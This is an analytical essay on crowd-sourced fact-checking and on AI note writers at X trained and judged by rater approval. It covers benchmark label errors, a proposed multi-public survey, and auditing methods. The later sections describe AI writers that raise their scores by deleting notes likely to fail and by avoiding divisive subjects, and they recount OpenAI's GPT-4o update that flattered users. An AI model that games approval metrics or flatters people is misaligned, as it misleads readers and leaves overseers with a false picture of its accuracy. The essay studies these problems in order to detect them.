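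*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified. Some of the researchers work at User Rights. Where users challenged a restriction and the platform was supposed to provide the content, 66% of rulings were based on information being missing, and nearly all of those favored the user. The 84.4% therefore partly measures how well platforms cooperate, which matters to users but doesn't show how often moderators were wrong.

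Organized groups also affect the mix of cases. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about 2,100 complaints about posts that platforms had left up, and nearly half came from three organizations that look for hate speech. The centre upheld 68% of their complaints. One of them, digiQ, mostly submitted Slovak posts that automated filters had missed or never checked, and won 84% of its reviewed cases. This is strong evidence that platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, but it doesn't show what share they miss, because digiQ went looking for violations.

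The Appeals Centre's figures mostly reflect the users who file appeals. Its forms are available in only seven languages, and many users may not know that it exists. To estimate how common mistakes are, someone has to check a random sample of all decisions, including those on posts that nobody reported.

### Asking several publics about the same posts

A regulator could find out how much the choice of judges matters by having several groups of the public judge the same decisions. It would draw 1,000 decisions at random from a platform's records, including decisions to leave posts up, with extra cases from subjects where violations are common. A separate sample of appealed decisions would show how much they differ from the rest.

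Six groups might judge every post: a representative sample of adults, regular users of the platform, supporters of each of the two main parties, members of the groups that hateful posts most often target, and trained reviewers. They would all see the same context and answer the fact, rule and norm questions separately. Other members of each group would rate how harmful the post is, which would avoid the problem with people's own scores in Chen and Lee's simulation.

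With 100 people per group, the share who want a post removed would have a margin of error of about ten points. Each question would then need 600,000 answers, not many more than the number of ratings Chen and Lee used. At the nine cents per rating that Allen and colleagues paid, one question would cost about $54,000, though trained reviewers and members of small groups would cost more.

The regulator would publish each group's results separately, with false positives and false negatives, before anyone combined them. Suppose one AI system matches the representative sample on 88% of posts but the targeted groups on only 75%, while a second system matches both on 85%. A developer who saw only the representative sample's results would choose the first system, but might choose the second after seeing both sets. If one system did better with every group, the choice of group wouldn't affect which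 system to use. If the ranking changed from group to group, the platform would have to say whose judgment it was following and defend that choice. On questions of fact, records could show which groups had been right.

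## What happens when AI is trained and graded on public approval

Developers already grade language models against notes that X's raters approved, and train models to write notes that raters will approve. In both cases, a model can score higher by repeating a mistake that the raters share.

### A test made from published notes

*CommunityFact* tests how well language models tell true claims from false ones. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, extracted short factual claims from published notes from 2025 and the posts they corrected. A claim counted as false if it came from the post and the note refuted it, and as true if the note asserted or confirmed it. This produced 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages.

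The creators then checked 361 of the claims. All of the labels matched the notes, but only 90.3% matched the auditors' own judgment of the facts. Raters didn't cause all of the mismatches, because GPT-5.5 sometimes changed a claim's meaning, for example by softening "the highest" to "among the highest", and other claims depended on disputed framings, such as the status of Kashmir. The auditors could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, so some of the mismatched labels may be unproven rather than wrong. However, the auditors could see each note and label while judging the claims, which may have made them more likely to agree.

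If the auditors were right, a flawless model would score only about 90% on this test, and a higher score would mean matching some of the wrong labels. Here are two invented models and 1,000 claims, 97 of them mislabeled:

| | Flawless model | Model that imitates the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels matched | 903 of 903 | 870 of 903 |
| Wrong labels matched | 0 of 97 | 80 of 97 |
| Score on the test | 90.3% | 95.0% |
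| Claims judged correctly | 100% | 88.7% |

The best model tested, Grok 4.3 with web search, scored 83.8 on a version of F1 that averages the scores for true and false claims. Suppose this means it matched about 84% of the labels. Its real accuracy could then be as low as 74%, if it repeated every wrong label, or as high as 94%, if it repeated none. If its mistakes were unrelated to those in the labels, its accuracy would be about 92%, slightly higher than that of the labels.

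The creators also gave the models the web links that each note cited. Grok's score rose by 2.0 points, and the score of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose by 1.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The creators conclude that models verify claims better with the sources people found helpful, and they propose training models to find such sources. But the links came from the same notes as the labels. A model that reads a note's sources is more likely to reach the note's conclusion even when the note is wrong, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with the notes rather than better fact-checking.

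### When the AI is better than its graders

Developers usually count every mismatch with ground truth as the AI's error. That becomes misleading as the AI's accuracy approaches that of the labels. Let a be the share of true-or-false claims that the AI judges correctly and g the share of labels that are correct. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

share of mismatches that are the AI's errors = g(1 − a) / [g(1 − a) + a(1 − g)]

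With labels that are right 90% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| AI's accuracy | Claims on which AI and label differ | Share of those that are the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |
| 99% | 11% | 8% |

A developer who corrected a 95% accurate model every time it disagreed with these labels would be wrong about two times in three.

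It isn't clear exactly where current models fall in this table. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which an older model, Grok 3, agreed with three hired fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. The simple crowds in Godel and colleagues' experiment fell about ten points short of the benchmark set by that study's fact-checkers. Because the two studies used different posts, we can't conclude that the model was better than the crowds, but developers have a reason not to assume that the crowd is right when it disagrees with a model.

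A developer can have reviewers check the mismatches against records. They should also check a sample of the matches, especially if the model was trained on similar notes, because it may have learned the same errors.

### Replacing the public with a panel of models

If models are becoming better judges than crowds, developers could use them as graders. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) propose taking the majority vote of 10 to 15 language models when collecting enough human labels is too expensive. They tested this with eleven models on four public datasets. The majority vote did best at sorting Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories, with an F1 of 0.987, and did worse at classifying why one scientific paper cited another.

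None of the four tasks involved moderation, and deciding whether a summary describes a company or an athlete is much easier than judging a new rumor about a vote count. The datasets also date from 2011 to 2019, so the answers may have been in some of the models' training data.

De-Marcos and colleagues say that agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer is right, and they recommend choosing models from different developers to reduce correlated errors. That may not be enough, because the nine models that Kohli tested came from seven developers but were equivalent to only about two independent judges. De-Marcos and colleagues' estimates of each model's skill are also circular, despite their claim to the contrary, because they are based on how often the model agrees with the majority. A model that shares the majority's mistakes therefore scores higher than one that avoids them.

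Wack and Warren had a second AI system, Perplexity, check a sample of Grok's verdicts. Among the posts that Perplexity could settle, the two systems' verdicts matched for 84.2% of those Grok rated "true" and 79.8% of those it rated "false". This is good evidence that Grok wasn't simply confirming or denying everything. But both systems rely on published information, so a false story that dominates search results could lead both to a wrong verdict.

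A panel of models is still an inexpensive way to find hard cases, since a developer can use the models' disagreements to choose which posts people should examine. On questions about norms, a panel can at most predict what the public would say, and the developer would need a survey to check the prediction.

### A program that writes for raters

X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025. Over the next seven months, AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of published notes, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), an analysis of X's data by the think tank R Street. Indicator reported that by May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all published notes.

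The largest AI writer is a program called the Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it wrote 52% of the notes published in June 2026. They work on Community Notes and built the program, which operates in five steps:

1. A model predicts which posts will end up with a published note and drops many of the others.
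2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three drafts apiece. One version had extra training on "what people previously found helpful".
3. Other models reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. One compares each draft with the program's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures.
4. The program submits the surviving drafts to human raters.
5. It checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that it expects to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

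Some of these steps also check evidence. Grok can decline to write if it can't find good sources, and one of the models in the third step compares images in the post with images in the cited source. But the program mostly tries to predict approval. In June it produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, so human raters never saw about five out of six. X published about 3,600 of the submitted drafts.

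A draft can seem unlikely to win approval because it's wrong, or because it's right about something that divides raters. Similarly, if the first few raters belong to a group that an accurate note offends, the program's deletion step may remove the note before anyone else can respond.

X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of published notes minus the number rejected, divided by the total. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Suppose half of a writer's notes are about scams, with a hit rate of 20%, and half are about elections, with a hit rate of zero because the camps disagree. Its overall rate is 10%. If it stopped writing about elections, its rate would rise to 20% and it could submit ten times as many notes. This gives AI writers a strong reason to avoid subjects on which notes already tend to go unpublished.

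The program's output can also feed back into training and testing. If X retrains Grok on published notes from June, the program will have written more than half of them. An updated *CommunityFact* built from those notes would partly grade Grok against answers Grok had written. Human raters would have approved those answers, but any error they missed would be in both the training data and the test.

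### What the higher ratings show

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the fairest comparison of AI and human notes. Li and Bakker built a separate AI writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. It wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

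X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. That comparison is unfair to the AI because it could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore compared the individual ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1. In one version of their analysis, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. That small difference on the right is weak support for the claim that people across the political spectrum preferred AI notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

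R Street reports a much larger gap, with X publishing 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Part of that gap arises because X never publishes notes saying that a post is not misleading, which made up about 18% of the human notes. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8%. AI writers also choose from posts on which users have already requested a note, while people can write notes on any post.

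R Street prefers a different measure: of the notes that received a verdict, the share that raters found helpful. By that measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8% of the time and human notes 68.5%. But the measure leaves out every note on which the camps disagreed, and a writer can raise their score by deleting notes that are about to fail. If raters were going to approve 18 of a writer's notes and reject 8, the success rate would be 69%. Deleting six of those eight before their verdicts would raise it to 90% without improving any of the notes.

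Both studies use raters' approval as the measure of quality, so neither can show that AI notes are more accurate. The reasons raters gave provide a clue. Li and Bakker compared the tags that raters attached to AI and human notes on the same posts:

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
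| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The first two rows show shares of favorable ratings and the other three show shares of critical ones, with "somewhat helpful" ratings counted in both. Among critical ratings, raters tagged AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, and the difference could be chance. The AI's advantage seems to lie in its sources and tone. AI notes drew fewer critical ratings, so raters may have called them incorrect less often overall, though these tags only record raters' opinions.

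Citing better sources is some evidence that a note is more accurate. Li and Bakker checked the cited sites against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and those in AI notes scored 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.2 for those in human notes. However, the ratings covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human ones. A note can also cite a good source that doesn't support its claim.

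*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) provides more evidence that raters respond to substance. It studies notes that Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about what X should allow. Notes gained the most in helpfulness after someone challenged their main claim, which suggests that raters don't care only about style. But the study also measured improvement by ratings, so it can't show that the revised notes were more accurate.

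### Why approval can rise without accuracy

A simple model shows how training on approval could improve ratings much more than facts. Suppose a note's rating is the sum of its accuracy and its appeal, which includes its tone and how familiar its sources are. If a program writes many drafts and keeps the highest-rated ones, and accuracy and appeal are unrelated, then on average:

share of the improvement that is accuracy = variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of appeal)

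If the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of accuracy, its variance is four times as large, so accuracy accounts for only a fifth of the improvement. That share is smaller if accurate drafts tend to be less appealing. In this example, if the correlation between accuracy and appeal is below −0.5, keeping the highest-rated drafts makes the notes less accurate on average.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

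OpenAI's tests before the release hadn't stopped the flattering model. The standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked, so its tests could miss problems caused by training on approval. OpenAI later said it would block a release over concerns about a model's behavior, even if user tests looked good.

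Community Notes has some protection against flattery. A chatbot's user rates an answer written for that user, so the chatbot gains directly from flattering them. An AI note writer has to satisfy people in opposing camps, and it would usually lose one camp's support by flattering the other. But it can still gain by writing what both camps already believe, avoiding subjects that divide them, or sounding more certain than its evidence allows. Raters who try to predict the verdict would make this worse, because the AI would then be learning from their guesses about how other raters will vote.

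### Who decides what appears

X's engineers answer that people remain in charge. Miller and colleagues describe the founding principle as "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show". AI notes go through the same scoring as human ones, raters can see that an AI wrote them, and the Community Writer's code is public.

The raters do stop some errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found AI notes that got basic facts wrong. One, written months into Donald Trump's second term, claimed that his presidency had ended in January 2021, and raters kept it from being published. An AI bot had also written the unpublished note about the Boston protest video.

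However, raters can approve only the notes they are shown. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, written with Alexios Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman, reports that X itself ran the six accounts that used the Community Writer, and that these accounts wrote 55% of all published notes in September 2026. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power that Community Notes was meant to give its users. X doesn't choose the verdicts, but its software selects the posts and facts covered in most of the notes that readers see.

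DiResta suggests that X's advantage comes from scale and access as much as quality. When deleted notes are counted, about 9% of the notes by X's AI writers are approved, roughly the same rate as for other leading bots and lower than for some prolific human writers. But X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders must pay.

Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number that appear. That number can grow simply because X submits more notes. At a 9% approval rate, 40,000 submissions produce 3,600 published notes and 80,000 would produce 7,200, even if raters thought no better of them. Miller and colleagues similarly infer that people saw no need to write alternatives to AI notes, because 42% of posts with published notes had only AI notes. Some people may have been satisfied with the AI notes, but others may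 not have had time to write one or may never have seen the post.

Having one program write so many notes also makes its mistakes more dangerous. A volunteer who misreads a type of government table may get a few notes wrong, but the Community Writer could repeat the same error in hundreds. The program learns from notes that raters reject, so it may stop making mistakes that they catch. But a mistake that they miss would count as a success, which could make the program more likely to repeat it.

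DiResta has also built an AI writer to correct election rumors, and approves each of its notes before submitting it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes two obstacles. Many official websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. An accurate, neutral note may also fail to win consensus, as in the Los Angeles case, where DiResta found that AI bots had written 13 of the unpublished notes. An AI writer trained only on approval would learn from such cases to avoid election rumors.

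### Auditing notes that raters like equally

To find out whether AI writers are becoming more accurate or better at pleasing raters, researchers need a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on ratings. Miller and colleagues cite the medical study of vaccine notes, but those notes were written long before X allowed AI writers.

A better test would compare AI and human notes that raters like equally. Researchers would pair AI notes with human notes that have nearly the same helpfulness score, on the same subject and in the same language, and on the same post where possible. They would include notes both above and below the publication threshold, as well as notes that AI writers had deleted. They would match deleted notes using the ratings that both notes in a pair had received up to the same point.

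Reviewers would check each note against primary records without knowing its author or ratings. Beforehand, one person would rewrite all the notes in the same plain style, because reviewers might otherwise recognize the AI's writing or be swayed by the same polish as the raters. A second person would confirm that the rewriting hadn't changed any claims. Reviewers would record separately whether the note was accurate, whether its sources supported it, and whether it addressed the post's main claim.

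If ratings reflect accuracy equally well for AI and human writers, AI and human notes with the same ratings should be equally accurate. If the AI notes were wrong more often, part of their approval would come from fitting raters' tastes better. If they were wrong less often, raters would be underrating them. With about 330 notes of each kind, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 97% and 92% accuracy.

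X could repeat the audit whenever it retrains its writer, using posts that weren't in the new version's training data. It would compare the versions on the same posts, including divisive ones, and count the posts each version skipped. If approval rose while accuracy stayed the same, the training would only have made the notes more agreeable. If accuracy rose only because the new version skipped election rumors, X could tell from the count of skipped posts.
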